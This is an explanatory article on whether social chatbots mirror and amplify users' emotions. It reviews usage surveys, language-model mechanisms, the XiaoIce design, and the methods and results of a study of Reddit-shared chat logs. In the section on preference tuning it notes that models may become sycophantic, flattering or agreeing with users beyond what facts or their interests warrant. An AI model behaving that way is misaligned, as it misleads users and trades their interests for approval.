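# Emotional mirroring and amplification of positive emotion by social chatbots

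## Social chatbots and how emotional exchange builds closeness

A social chatbot, or AI companion, is a conversational system offered for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support rather than for completing tasks. Replika and Character.AI are two prominent services, and Chai and Nomi are similar. People talk to these systems about their days, moods and relationships, and the chatbot replies in emotional language, writing that it is glad, worried, proud or in love.

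Suppose a user types that she has passed her driving test on the third attempt, and the chatbot replies that it is so happy for her it could dance around the room. The reply matches her emotion, since both messages express joy. But a chatbot mirrors emotion only if its replies express the user's emotion more often or more strongly than chance would predict, and a chatbot that responds to everyone with delight would have matched her too. The reply also seems to heighten the emotion, since it is much more effusive than her one plain sentence. Amplification is always relative to a reference point, though, and the answer could change if one compared the reply with the chatbot's usual tone instead of with her message. Whether the chatbot should reply this way is a separate question. Hardly anyone would object when the news is a driving test. If she had announced that she had bet her savings on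 a horse, the same words would have matched and heightened her joy just as well, but a good friend might have answered differently.

### Services and users

The term "social chatbot" predates today's services. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, applied it to XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft released in China in 2014. They distinguished social chatbots from assistants such as Siri by purpose. Designers want an assistant to finish the task and end the conversation quickly, but they want a social chatbot to keep the conversation going.

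Chatbots have given emotional replies since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's text, and when a user mentioned being depressed, it replied that it was sorry to hear that. Kenneth Colby's PARRY, from the 1970s, simulated a paranoid person and included a crude model of its own emotions, so its replies turned hostile when its anger level was high. According to *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (Figueroa-Torres, 2024), the way people took to ELIZA made Weizenbaum a strong critic of such systems and of the dependency they might create.

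How many people use social chatbots depends heavily on the definition. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026: 4% said they use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 3% use Character.AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a far larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, based on a May 2026 survey. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Within that group, only 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those who had turned to one when lonely make up a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%, so the two surveys probably give similar estimates for companionship in the narrow sense.

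The Center's group also did most of its talking outside dedicated services, with 83% having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. Teenagers may differ. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* describes a survey by Common Sense Media, an organisation concerned with children and media, in which 72% of 1,060 US teenagers had tried an AI companion by spring 2025 and over half used one at least a few times a month.

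### How a language model picks up a user's tone

Today's social chatbots run on large language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers don't have to program these systems to respond to joy with joy, since the tendency can arise at several points.

It starts with the training data. Developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing, a good deal of it dialogue. People mostly greet good news with congratulations and bad news with sympathy, and a model that predicts human replies well has to pick up that regularity. For a reply R made of tokens r₁ to r_N, the model's probability is

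$$P(R \mid S, C) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(r_t \mid S, C, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where C is the conversation so far and S is whatever text the developer places in front of it. The user's tone sits inside C, so it can influence every token of the reply.

S usually holds a persona prompt, which gives the chatbot a name, character and manner, such as those of an affectionate girlfriend or a sardonic vampire. Users can often write part of this prompt. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28% of respondents had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. A warm persona makes cheerful wording more likely whatever the user has written, so it can explain a joyful reply without any mirroring.

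A conversation accumulates the chatbot's own replies along with the user's messages. After five delighted messages, the sixth is likely to be delighted too, so a mood can reinforce itself. Users also adapt. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines linguistic accommodation, the tendency of speakers to adjust their language to a partner's, and considers whether users drift towards models as well as whether models drift towards users. If the two sound alike late in a chat, either may have adapted to the other.

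Developers then tune the model on human preferences. Raters compare candidate replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. If raters like warmth and agreement, the model produces more of both, which raises the risk of sycophancy (agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant). Tuning can also make a model less responsive to emotion. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) compared the model's answers to emotionally worded and neutral queries. Emotional wording affected how positive or negative the answers were, except on sensitive subjects such as politics and medical ethics, where tone made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that safety tuning suppresses the effect there. They tested the kind of queries people put to a general assistant, and a companion with a persona and a long history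 might behave differently.

There is also some evidence about how models represent emotion internally. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) critically assesses work by Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations track the emotional tone of the conversation and causally influence the output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports from the same work that the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This seems important for mirroring, because a model that represents sadness as belonging to the user can write a comforting reply instead of a sad one.

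Researchers disagree about whether these states count as emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues leave consciousness aside and claim only that the states function like emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* objects that the states change only the output, whereas emotions in living things reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. Chatbots can mirror a user's emotions in text whichever view is right.

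When a user shares good news, the chatbot's persona, the human dialogue it was trained on and the preferences of raters all favour a joyful reply, so it is hard to tell which of them produced it. Bad news makes their effects easier to distinguish, because a relentlessly sunny persona favours cheerfulness, human dialogue favours sympathy, and raters' preferences could favour either.

### Mimicry, synchrony and intimacy

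Psychologists studied emotional matching between people long before there were chatbots to test. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) applies concepts from that research to AI companions, using more than 17,000 conversations that users posted on Reddit.

Emotional mimicry is the automatic, largely unconscious imitation of another person's emotional expression, such as smiling back at someone who smiles. The classic research studied faces, voices and bodies. Chu and colleagues summarise more recent work that finds something similar in writing, where people match each other's emotional words and general tone. In emotional synchrony, two people's emotional states rise and fall together over time. Mimicry and synchrony both make partners feel in tune and help them steady each other's moods.

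The interpersonal process model of intimacy gives a fuller account of how closeness develops. One person discloses something about herself, and her partner responds. If the response leaves her feeling understood, validated and cared for, which psychologists call perceived responsiveness, she finds it easier to disclose more. Trust and closeness build as this cycle repeats many times.

In the driving test example, the user mentions that she failed twice and told nobody. The chatbot replies that keeping it to herself must have been hard and that it is proud of her for going back. If she takes this as understanding, she may go on to say why she told nobody, which is more personal than the test itself. Her perception of the reply is what carries the cycle forward. The model requires only that the discloser believe she is understood and cared for, whether or not the partner feels anything, and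 a well-worded text can create that belief.

Perceived responsiveness, the belief that a partner understands, validates and cares about us, may be weaker when the partner is a machine. Chu and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that a reply was artificial found it less sincere and felt less understood. Survey figures from the Imagining the Digital Future Center fit this fairly well. Among the people it classed as companion users, 55% agreed that AI validates their feelings, 43% that it understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Caring may come last because people find it hardest to attribute to software. In the same group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. A single survey cannot show whether feeling understood led to the disclosures or the reverse, and most of these people were not using a dedicated companion service.

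Mimicry and responsiveness usually go together when someone shares good news, but not always when the news is bad, because a partner who responds to despair with despair may not make the person feel cared for.

### Emotional matching as a design aim before language models

Engineers were building emotional matching into chatbots by hand before large language models became dominant. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one such procedure. XiaoIce first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with a singer's name. Classifiers then label the topic and the user's intent, opinion and emotion, including how the emotion has changed during the conversation. These labels and the user's profile make up the query empathy vector, e_Q.

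From e_Q a set of heuristics computes a second list of values, the response empathy vector e_R. It specifies the emotion, opinion and intent that the reply should express, along with the traits of XiaoIce's persona, an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. The part of the system that writes new replies combines the two vectors:

$$v = \sigma(W_Q^{\top} e_Q + W_R^{\top} e_R)$$

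The matrices W hold learned weights, and σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses v to generate each word of the reply, so the emotional specification influences the whole sentence. XiaoIce also retrieves candidate replies from databases, and it uses the same two vectors to choose among all the candidates.

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as XiaoIce sharing the user's feeling, but in their worked example the reply is more positive than the user's mood. The user has gone from sad and nervous to neutral, and his opinion of the singer under discussion is also neutral. A designed rule nevertheless set the response vector for that turn to happy and positive. This is one turn from one conversation, so it cannot show how often the system did the same.

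XiaoIce's designers wanted it to raise the user's mood. Shum and colleagues describe a chat after midnight that lasted 34 turns over 31 minutes. XiaoIce detected that the user felt "lost" and tried to cheer her up. The detected emotion moved to happiness and love, then back to sadness. XiaoIce asked more questions, and she began to talk about her relationship with her boyfriend. Shum and colleagues write that she felt much better by the end. They chose the example themselves, and the emotional readings came from their own system.

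Other engineers settled for plain mirroring. Svikhnushina and Pu (2020), in *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, point out that some had trained models to copy the patterns of human dialogue, while others had explicitly minimised the emotional distance between message and reply. Whether users wanted this was another matter, and in October 2019 Svikhnushina and Pu interviewed 18 people, for about 40 minutes each, to find out. Sixteen of them were interested in chatbots with better emotional abilities. The replies that they repeatedly described wanting depended on the emotion:

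| What the user feels | What the chatbot should express |
| --- | --- |
| Happiness | Happiness |
| Loneliness or sadness | Compassion and interest |
| Anger | Disengagement |
| Disappointment | Motivation |
| Frustration | Non-judging support |

Happiness was the only emotion that participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's study wanted a chatbot to mirror, so the researchers advised designers to mirror positive emotions and treat negative ones with care. When sad or frustrated, participants wanted specific feedback, such as advice or a change of subject, and not just a sympathetic listener. One participant imagined a chatbot that would refuse to keep talking to an angry user until the user had calmed down. Several also said that overly positive replies from someone they barely knew would seem odd and awkward.

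Interviews with 18 people, most of them European and many of them young, are weak evidence for a general rule. The interviewers also chose participants with little experience of chatbots, so that the faults of existing products would not influence their answers. None of the 18 had ever used a dedicated chatbot for open-ended conversation, so the table records what they expected to like. Someone who is lonely and talking to a real chatbot may prefer something else.

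## Shared chat logs as evidence, and how emotion is scored in them

Researchers need to see both sides of a conversation to tell whether a chatbot mirrors its user's emotions, but the companies that run social chatbots hold most of these records. Users publish a small share of them, including screenshots that Replika and Character.AI users post on Reddit of chats that moved, amused or annoyed them. Chu and colleagues compiled these user-shared logs into a corpus, which provides much of the evidence for emotional mirroring by social chatbots.

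### From screenshots to conversations

Chu and colleagues collected posts from nine forums, covering January 2022 to December 2023. They discarded posts by bot accounts and posts marked as deleted or removed. The remaining 321,273 posts contained 107,033 images, of which 39,554 were screenshots of a chat with a chatbot. Character.AI's main forum supplied 57% of the images and Replika's main forum 30%, so the data mostly cover two services. Three other forums, whose names advertise uncensored or sexual chat, supplied 9%.

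Chu and colleagues then extracted the text from the pictures using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text. They wrote a separate prompt for each forum's layout to explain how to recognise the speakers. In one layout, a lighter bubble near the right edge came from the user and a darker bubble near the left edge from the chatbot. Each bubble counted as a turn. The researchers merged consecutive bubbles from the same speaker and kept a conversation only if both speakers appeared in it.

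Three annotators then checked 200 screenshots. The model was 98.94% accurate at copying the words, 92.59% at numbering the turns in order, and 88.89% at identifying the speaker. Chu and colleagues summarise this as roughly 90% accuracy, which is respectable, but a study of mirroring depends most on the speaker labels, and about one in nine of those was wrong.

The effect of those errors on the results depends on their form. If the model swaps the speakers throughout a chat, the two sides remain as similar as they were, but the study attributes the chatbot's cheerfulness to the user and the user's swearing to the chatbot. Average differences between users and chatbots then look smaller than they are. If the model instead splits one joyful chatbot message between the two speakers, both appear joyful, and the study records mirroring that never happened. The published accuracy figures do not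 separate these cases, so it is hard to say whether the errors inflate the measured mirroring or mostly add noise.

In the late 2025 version of the study, the researchers also filtered out conversations without an emotional spike, meaning a user turn in which at least one emotion score exceeds 0.5. This removed more than half of the chats in the original screenshots and left 17,822 conversations with 114,268 turns, a median of six turns per conversation.

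### How the classifier scores a message

The emotion scores come from a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often use for analysing text. Its developer trained it further on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions and a neutral category. For any text, the classifier produces a raw number z for each of the 28 labels and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

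$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

Here k stands for one label, such as joy. The classifier scores each label separately, so a message can score high on several emotions or on none, and the scores need not add up to 1.

Chu and colleagues kept eight of the emotions: joy, love, optimism, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Three of these are positive, four are negative, and surprise can be either. To reduce noise, they also counted scores below 0.05 as zero.

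The user in the driving test example might write, "I cried in the car afterwards, but I passed!" The raw numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the real procedure.

| Emotion | Raw number | Score | Value in the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joy | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Relief | 0.5 | 0.62 | Dropped |
| Sadness | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Optimism | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0 |
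| Anger, disgust, fear and love (each) | −4.0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The joy score exceeds 0.5, so this message counts as a spike and her conversation enters the later corpus. Most readers would probably say she is relieved. Relief is one of the 27 GoEmotions labels but not one of the eight that Chu and colleagues kept, so the scores don't record it. The message also gets some sadness for the word "cried", although nothing in it suggests that she is still sad.

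### When sympathy registers as sadness

The same weakness causes more trouble with bad news. Suppose a user writes that his dog died last night and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry you're sad." A human reader sees sympathy, but the classifier works from the wording. Because "sorry" and "sad" often appear in messages by sad people, the reply can easily get a high sadness score. A second chatbot might reply that it is sad too, that everything dies and that nothing helps. That reply would also score high, so the measure barely distinguishes comforting the user from joining him in despair.

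A third chatbot might write, "I'm here. Tell me about him." Many people would find that the kindest of the three replies, but it contains hardly any sad words. GoEmotions has a caring label that might fit the reply, but Chu and colleagues left that label out as well. The reply could score zero on all eight emotions, as though the chatbot had not responded to the user's feelings. The people Svikhnushina and Pu interviewed wanted compassion from a chatbot when they were sad, and none of the eight scores measures it well.

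Joy is easier to score than sadness. When a chatbot writes "I'm so happy for you", joy is still the right label, even though the news is someone else's. Scores for positive emotions are therefore probably a better guide to mirroring than scores for sadness.

Role-play also makes emotion harder to score. A user who plays a furious vampire hunter may type a furious message while enjoying himself, and the classifier scores the character's anger. Chatbots also narrate gestures, and a stage direction in which the chatbot smiles can raise its joy score without any change in what it tells the user. Chu and colleagues found that "smile", "love" and "smirk" were among the words that most distinguished chatbots from users in the corpus, whereas users' distinctive words included "ok", "bro" and "wtf". "Wtf" could express delight, disgust or confusion, and the classifier has no tone of voice to help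 separate them. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, which suits Reddit users' style of writing, but romantic scenes full of stage directions were presumably rare in that data.

Classifier errors of this kind can make the link between users' and chatbots' emotions look weaker or stronger than it is. Random errors make it look weaker. But the two speakers often share a topic and its vocabulary. When a user writes "sad" and the chatbot repeats the word to console him, the same misjudgement affects both messages and makes the link look stronger.

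Chu and colleagues caution that the classifier inherits biases from its training data, for example across dialects and demographic groups. They had people check the transcription of the screenshots, but they describe no similar check of the emotion scores on companion chats. Annotators could do one fairly easily by reading a few hundred exchanges and judging whether each sad-sounding reply shares the user's sadness or responds to it.

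Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Her* that text expresses feelings only weakly and that their meaning depends on context. They consider existing classifiers too limited to follow a person's emotions closely over time, so they asked people how they felt. Chu and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether the emotional wording of one message is associated with that of another. Automatic scores are better suited to that question, but they cannot show whether either message matched what the user felt.

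### Two versions with different conversations

The June 2025 version of the study describes over 30,000 conversations, with 216,345 turns in total and a median of five turns per conversation. The late 2025 versions have the 17,822 conversations mentioned earlier. The difference comes mainly from the spike filter. In the June corpus, many users write little more than "ok" or "yep", and a chatbot's reply to such a message counts as much as its reply to news of a death. The later corpus concentrates on chats in which the user expressed something strongly at least once.

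The filter also raises users' average scores, because it selects chats by those scores. For example, suppose four chats each contain one user message, with joy scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the chatbot always replies with a joy score of 0.4. Users and the chatbot both average 0.4. The filter keeps only the last two chats, where users average 0.65, so the chatbot now appears much less joyful than its users even though its behaviour has not changed.

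Because the filter places no such condition on the chatbot, it biases comparisons of average levels towards showing users as more emotional, for both negative and positive emotions. The filter may therefore account for part of the difference if chatbots are less angry than users in the later corpus, but it could not explain a finding that chatbots are more joyful, because it biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

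Longer chats are also more likely to pass. If each user turn independently had a 20% chance of containing a spike, a chat with two user turns would pass 36% of the time and one with four would pass 59% of the time. This may be why the median rose from five turns to six.

For these reasons, figures from the two versions should not be mixed. Multiplying a percentage from the June text by 17,822 does not give a correct count of conversations for either corpus, and averages from the two versions cannot be fairly compared. The versions are easy to confuse because they have the same main title and the earlier text is still in circulation. The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, where Chu and colleagues work, lists the paper with its June abstract. The June text is also inconsistent in mentioning a significant result for pessimism, which is neither one of the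 eight emotions nor a GoEmotions label and is probably left over from an earlier analysis.

### Which chats people post

People seldom post screenshots of ordinary conversations. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus overrepresents extreme and boundary-pushing exchanges, and that their results describe publicly shared logs, not companion chats in general. This is a problem for any estimate of how common sexual, violent or abusive chats are, but its effect on estimates of mirroring is less obvious. Users may post replies that are touchingly well attuned, which would make mirroring look more common than it is, or absurd ones, such as a cheerful joke in answer to a confession of grief, which would make it look rarer. Determining which effect is larger would require a sample of chats that nobody posted.

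Users may also have influenced the replies they post. If a service lets them regenerate an answer, they can reject dull versions and share a more interesting one, and the screenshot doesn't show the rejected versions. Some of the most offensive posts are probably missing too, because the researchers discarded anything Reddit showed as deleted or removed.

Screenshots also leave out much of the conversation. Six turns amount to roughly three messages from each speaker, and they may come from the middle of a relationship that has lasted for months. The reader does not see the persona prompt, which might have told the chatbot to be adoring, or the earlier messages that set the mood, so it is hard to tell who was following whom. If the first visible message is a delighted one from the user, she appears to have set the tone, but she may have been answering a delightful message from the chatbot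 that was cropped out. A user who wants a laugh will also crop the screenshot at the punchline, so the corpus omits any concern the chatbot expressed in its next message.

The services have also changed. The newest chats in the corpus date from December 2023, so by late 2026 they are nearly three years old. Activity in Character.AI's forum surged only in late 2022. Companies changed their rules over time, and restrictions on erotic content caused an outcry among users. The corpus therefore pools chats from older systems that operated under different rules. Its results are good evidence about the social chatbots of 2022 and 2023, but newer data is needed to show whether they apply to current ones.

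### Other sources of conversations

Researchers can obtain chats in other ways, and each of them fills a gap that the Reddit screenshots leave while opening another.

| Source | What researchers see | What it can show best | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit screenshots | A few turns that a user chose to publish | How chatbots answer strong emotion in real chats | Ordinary chats and the turns before and after |
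| Donated logs | Whole sessions, with the user's survey answers | How a chat develops, and with what sort of user | People who decline to donate |
| Research platform | Whole chats, with reports of the user's mood | Whether the user's wording fits the user's feelings | Spontaneous use of a commercial service |
| Company records | Potentially every chat, with the settings behind it | How common a pattern is | Independent access |
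| Simulated users | Whole chats under conditions the researcher sets | Whether the user's emotion causes the chatbot's | Real people with something at stake |

Donated chats are most useful when they come with other information about the donor. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who use Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. These contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages per session, compared with six turns in a typical conversation from the later Reddit corpus. Each session starts with the chatbot's greeting, so the researchers can see who introduced an emotion, which screenshots often don't show. They can also compare donors' survey answers with what they do in their chats. Companionship was the main reason for using chatbots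 for 11.8% of the people surveyed, but 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, participants donated their chats by installing a Chrome extension that exported their Character.AI history to a file on their own computer. They could read the file and black out anything sensitive before uploading it. This protects donors but probably makes the logs milder than the original chats, whereas people tend to post the more lurid chats on Reddit. A pattern that appeared in both sources would therefore be more convincing. However, Zhang and colleagues used their logs to study topics and self-disclosure, so the two sources still need to be compared for turn-by-turn mirroring.

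People were more likely to donate their chat logs if they were single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them or had lower well-being. The supplement's text describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table and the note under it show that more intensive users were less likely to donate, so the text is probably wrong.

Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and then adjusts the main analysis for it. They estimated that chance from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but not from self-disclosure or well-being, so the correction for those two relies on the model's statistical assumptions. This seems important for research on emotion, because people who confide more are likely to have more emotional chats.

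Deng and colleagues wanted to record chats on Character.AI directly, but access restrictions and ethical constraints ruled this out, so they built an imitation. They took 500 popular characters from a directory of Character.AI characters, had one language model write backstories and typical scenes for them, and used another, GPT-4.1, to generate the replies. Over seven days, 102 people chatted with the characters, producing 17,305 exchanges. Three times a day, after five minutes of interaction, the researchers used a short survey to ask users to pick an emoji for their mood. Researchers can use data like these to test whether users whose messages look joyful feel joyful, which they can't establish with a classifier alone.

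The mood reports also have limits. Each covers several minutes of chat, so it cannot be tied to a single reply, and the survey interrupts the conversation whose effect it measures. The participants were adults in Australia who had used such services before and were not in treatment for mental illness. They received a gift card and knew researchers were recording them. About nine in ten thought the imitation was at least as good as they had expected, which suggests it was realistic but is not evidence that Character.AI's own chatbots would have given the same replies.

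A company's own records would let researchers answer some questions that they can't answer from any of these sources. The records could include chats that nobody would post or donate, along with the persona prompt, the model version and the date the user came back. Researchers could draw a random sample and estimate how often chatbots mirror a given emotion. But the company decides who sees the data and which results become public, so outsiders may get only hand-picked examples, like XiaoIce's chat after midnight.

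Simulated users make experiments possible. A researcher writes the user's messages, or has a language model write them, and sends them to a chatbot. To test for mirroring, she can keep the persona and the earlier conversation the same, change only whether the latest message is happy or neutral, and collect many replies to each. The effect of the happy message on joy is

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{joy}}(\text{replies to happy}) - \bar{s}_{\text{joy}}(\text{replies to neutral})$$

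where each term is the average joy score of the replies. A chatbot that greets everyone with delight has high averages in both conditions and a Δ near zero. A chatbot that mirrors joy has a clearly positive Δ. No collection of screenshots can separate the two so cleanly, because a user who writes happy messages may also have chosen a happy persona.

Scripted users are less realistic than real ones because they have no losses to grieve and no reason to return the next day. If a language model plays the user, both sides may also sound alike because similar models wrote them, and over a long chat this similarity would look like synchrony. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing the user's messages in advance, so that only the chatbot can adapt, but a fixed script soon stops making sense as a reply to the chatbot's messages.

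## Emotional mirroring: whether the chatbot follows the user's feelings

A chatbot mirrors an emotion if it expresses that emotion more often just after the user has expressed it than it does in general. For an emotion k, such as joy, the amount of mirroring is

$$M_k = P(\text{chatbot expresses } k \mid \text{user has just expressed } k) - P(\text{chatbot expresses } k)$$

Suppose a chatbot sounds joyful in 70% of all its replies. If it also sounds joyful in 70% of its replies to joyful messages, M is zero, and the chatbot is cheerful but doesn't mirror joy. If it sounds joyful in 85% of its replies to joyful messages, M is 0.15, so it mirrors joy as well as being generally cheerful.

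However, M can also be positive when the chatbot is following the topic rather than the user's emotion. If a user writes that he is devastated because his sister's wedding is off, and the chatbot replies in sad words, it may be mirroring his sadness, or it may be using sad words because people usually write about cancelled weddings that way. If he had written instead that he was glad the wedding was off, a chatbot that only followed the topic would still sound sad, while one that mirrored him would sound cheerful.

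Copying someone's style is also different from mirroring their feelings. The chatbot could adopt his short sentences and his habit of starting them with "I" without expressing any sadness, or it could express sadness in long, formal sentences.

Emotional contagion is a change in what somebody feels, as when a friend's gloom makes you gloomy too. Chat logs can't establish it, because a user who feels better after the chatbot's last reply can write the same words as one who feels worse. To detect contagion in users, researchers need mood reports like those Deng and colleagues collected. A chatbot can undergo contagion only if it has feelings, but it can mirror a user's emotions in text whether or not it has them.

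### Comparing whole conversations

Chu and colleagues tested the chats that Reddit users posted for mirroring in three ways. One test measured the emotional synchrony of whole conversations. Each message has eight emotion scores, and the researchers measured how far apart two messages are by the cosine distance between their lists of scores:

$$d(u, c) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot c}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

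Here u is the user's list and c is the chatbot's. The distance is 0 if the two messages express the same emotions in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no emotion in common. It doesn't depend on how strong the emotions are, so a mildly sad reply to a desperate message can count as a perfect match.

Two speakers may express the same emotion a message or two apart. To allow for this, the researchers used dynamic time warping, which can match one message with several on the other side as long as the order stays the same. The method builds up a running total:

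$$D(i, j) = d(u_i, c_j) + \min\{D(i-1, j),\; D(i, j-1),\; D(i-1, j-1)\}$$

D(i, j) is the smallest total distance for the user's first i messages and the chatbot's first j replies, and the last entry is the distance for the whole conversation.

Suppose the user in the driving test example first writes sadly about her two failures, then joyfully that she has passed, then joyfully about her plans to celebrate. The chatbot goes on commiserating for one message too long. With invented scores for joy and sadness only, the conversation looks like this:

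| Exchange | User (joy, sadness) | Chatbot (joy, sadness) | Cosine distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0 | 0, 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0 |

If we compare each message only with its own reply, the total distance is 1. Time warping pairs her sad message with both sad replies and her two joyful messages with the one joyful reply, so the total falls to 0. If the chatbot had been joyful throughout, the total would have been 1 even with warping, because her sad message could only have been paired with a joyful reply.

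Two cheerful speakers will sound alike even if neither pays attention to the other, so this distance means little without a baseline. For comparison, Chu and colleagues made 1,000 artificial pairs, each joining the user's side of one conversation to the chatbot's side of another. The real pairs were closer on average, by about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.74). If both sets of distances were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen real pair would be closer than a randomly chosen artificial pair about 70% of the time.

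This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot isn't giving stock replies, because a chatbot that followed the same cheerful sequence with everyone would match its own user's feelings no more closely than a stranger's.

Unequal message counts may account for some of the difference, however. Because turns alternate, the two sides of a real chat have nearly the same number of messages, but the two sides of an artificial pairing often don't. Warping a user's two messages onto a chatbot's five takes at least five steps, and each step can add to the total distance. Unless the researchers divided by the number of steps, shuffling would increase the distance even if nobody's emotions were related. They don't report such a correction or explain how they treated messages that score zero on all eight emotions, for which cosine distance is undefined.

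Time warping also treats the two speakers symmetrically, so it gives the same distance whether the chatbot follows the user or the user follows the chatbot.

### Matching each message with its reply

For the next test, Chu and colleagues paired each user message with the chatbot's immediate reply and labelled both by their dominant emotion, the one with the highest score. This gives a table with eight rows for the user's emotion and eight columns for the chatbot's. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of pairs in row i and column j would be

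$$E_{ij} = \frac{(\text{total of row } i) \times (\text{total of column } j)}{N}$$

where N is the number of pairs. The chi-squared statistic adds up how far the observed counts O depart from these, and Cramér's V converts the result to a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one):

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N(m-1)}}$$

Here m is the number of emotions. A chatbot that is always cheerful scores zero, because its high total for joy raises the expected counts as much as the observed counts.

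The study found a chi-squared of 11,105 and a V of 0.180. The paper does not state N in connection with this test, but the formula implies it:

$$N = \frac{11{,}105}{7 \times 0.180^2} \approx 49{,}000$$

With that many pairs, even a trivial association would be statistically significant, so V is the more informative figure. To see what 0.18 amounts to, consider an invented set of 1,000 pairs with only two emotions:

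| | Chatbot joyful | Chatbot sad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User joyful | 295 | 205 |
| User sad | 205 | 295 |

Every expected count is 250, so each cell contributes 45²/250, or 8.1, to chi-squared. Chi-squared is 32.4 and V is 0.18. The chatbot matches the user 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If there were eight equally common emotions and all mismatches were equally likely, the same V would mean that the chatbot matched the user about 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Real emotions are not equally common, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that the chatbot matches the user's emotion more often than chance would predict and still differs from it most of the time.

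V may understate the true association. The corpus has 114,268 turns, enough for at most about 57,000 pairs, so the test seems to include most of the available exchanges, even those with little emotion. A message whose highest score is 0.07 for surprise gets the same "surprise" label as one expressing intense amazement. Labels based on such low scores are close to random, which weakens the measured association. When the researchers kept only the pairs in which the user's message contained an emotional spike, V rose to 0.230.

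Chu and colleagues also found that replies matched each of the eight user emotions more often than expected by chance, even after they corrected for multiple tests. Replies that did not match still tended to have the same valence (positive or negative tone) as the user's message. For example, frightened users got sad or angry replies more often than expected by chance, and joyful replies less often.

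The p-value for this test is less trustworthy than V because the chi-squared test assumes that the pairs are independent. Each conversation contributes nearly three pairs on average, and pairs from the same conversation share a user, a chatbot and often a mood. With 49,000 pairs, the conclusion that some association exists probably still holds.

### Estimating the effect of each emotion

Messages often express more than one emotion, and a dominant label discards all but one. The remaining test was a regression that kept all the scores. For each chatbot emotion k, Chu and colleagues fitted

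$$s_k^{\text{chatbot}} = \beta_{0k} + \sum_{j=1}^{8} \beta_{jk}\, s_j^{\text{user}} + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient β for user emotion j and chatbot emotion k is the change in the chatbot's score for k associated with a one-point increase in the user's score for j, when the user's seven other scores stay the same. The intercept β₀ is the chatbot's score for k when all the user's scores are zero, so it includes any constant cheerfulness that doesn't depend on the user's emotions.

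Suppose, using invented values, that the chatbot's joy has an intercept of 0.10 and coefficients of 0.20 for the user's joy and −0.05 for her sadness. When she wrote that she had cried in the car but had passed, her message scored 0.73 for joy and 0.27 for sadness. The predicted joy of the reply is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.73 − 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.23. A chatbot that expressed the same joy whatever the user felt might have an intercept of 0.50 and coefficients of zero.

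In the real data, when users expressed more of any of the eight emotions, the reply tended to score higher on the same emotion. The link was strongest for love, fear, joy and sadness.

The regression also showed where chatbots depart from plain copying. When users expressed more sadness, chatbots expressed less joy but more optimism. Anger and fear went with less joy, optimism and love in the reply, and positive emotions went with less anger and sadness. (One sentence in the paper lists sadness among the emotions that suppress optimism, but the next sentence reports that it raises optimism, which seems to be the actual result.)

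Chu and colleagues interpret the response to sadness as emotional support, which seems plausible. A friend might answer sad news with "I'm so sorry, I hope tomorrow is easier", which expresses sympathy and hope but no joy. Because the classifier tends to score sympathy as sadness, the sadness coefficient alone probably overstates how much chatbots commiserate. The rise in optimism helps show that they are also comforting the user.

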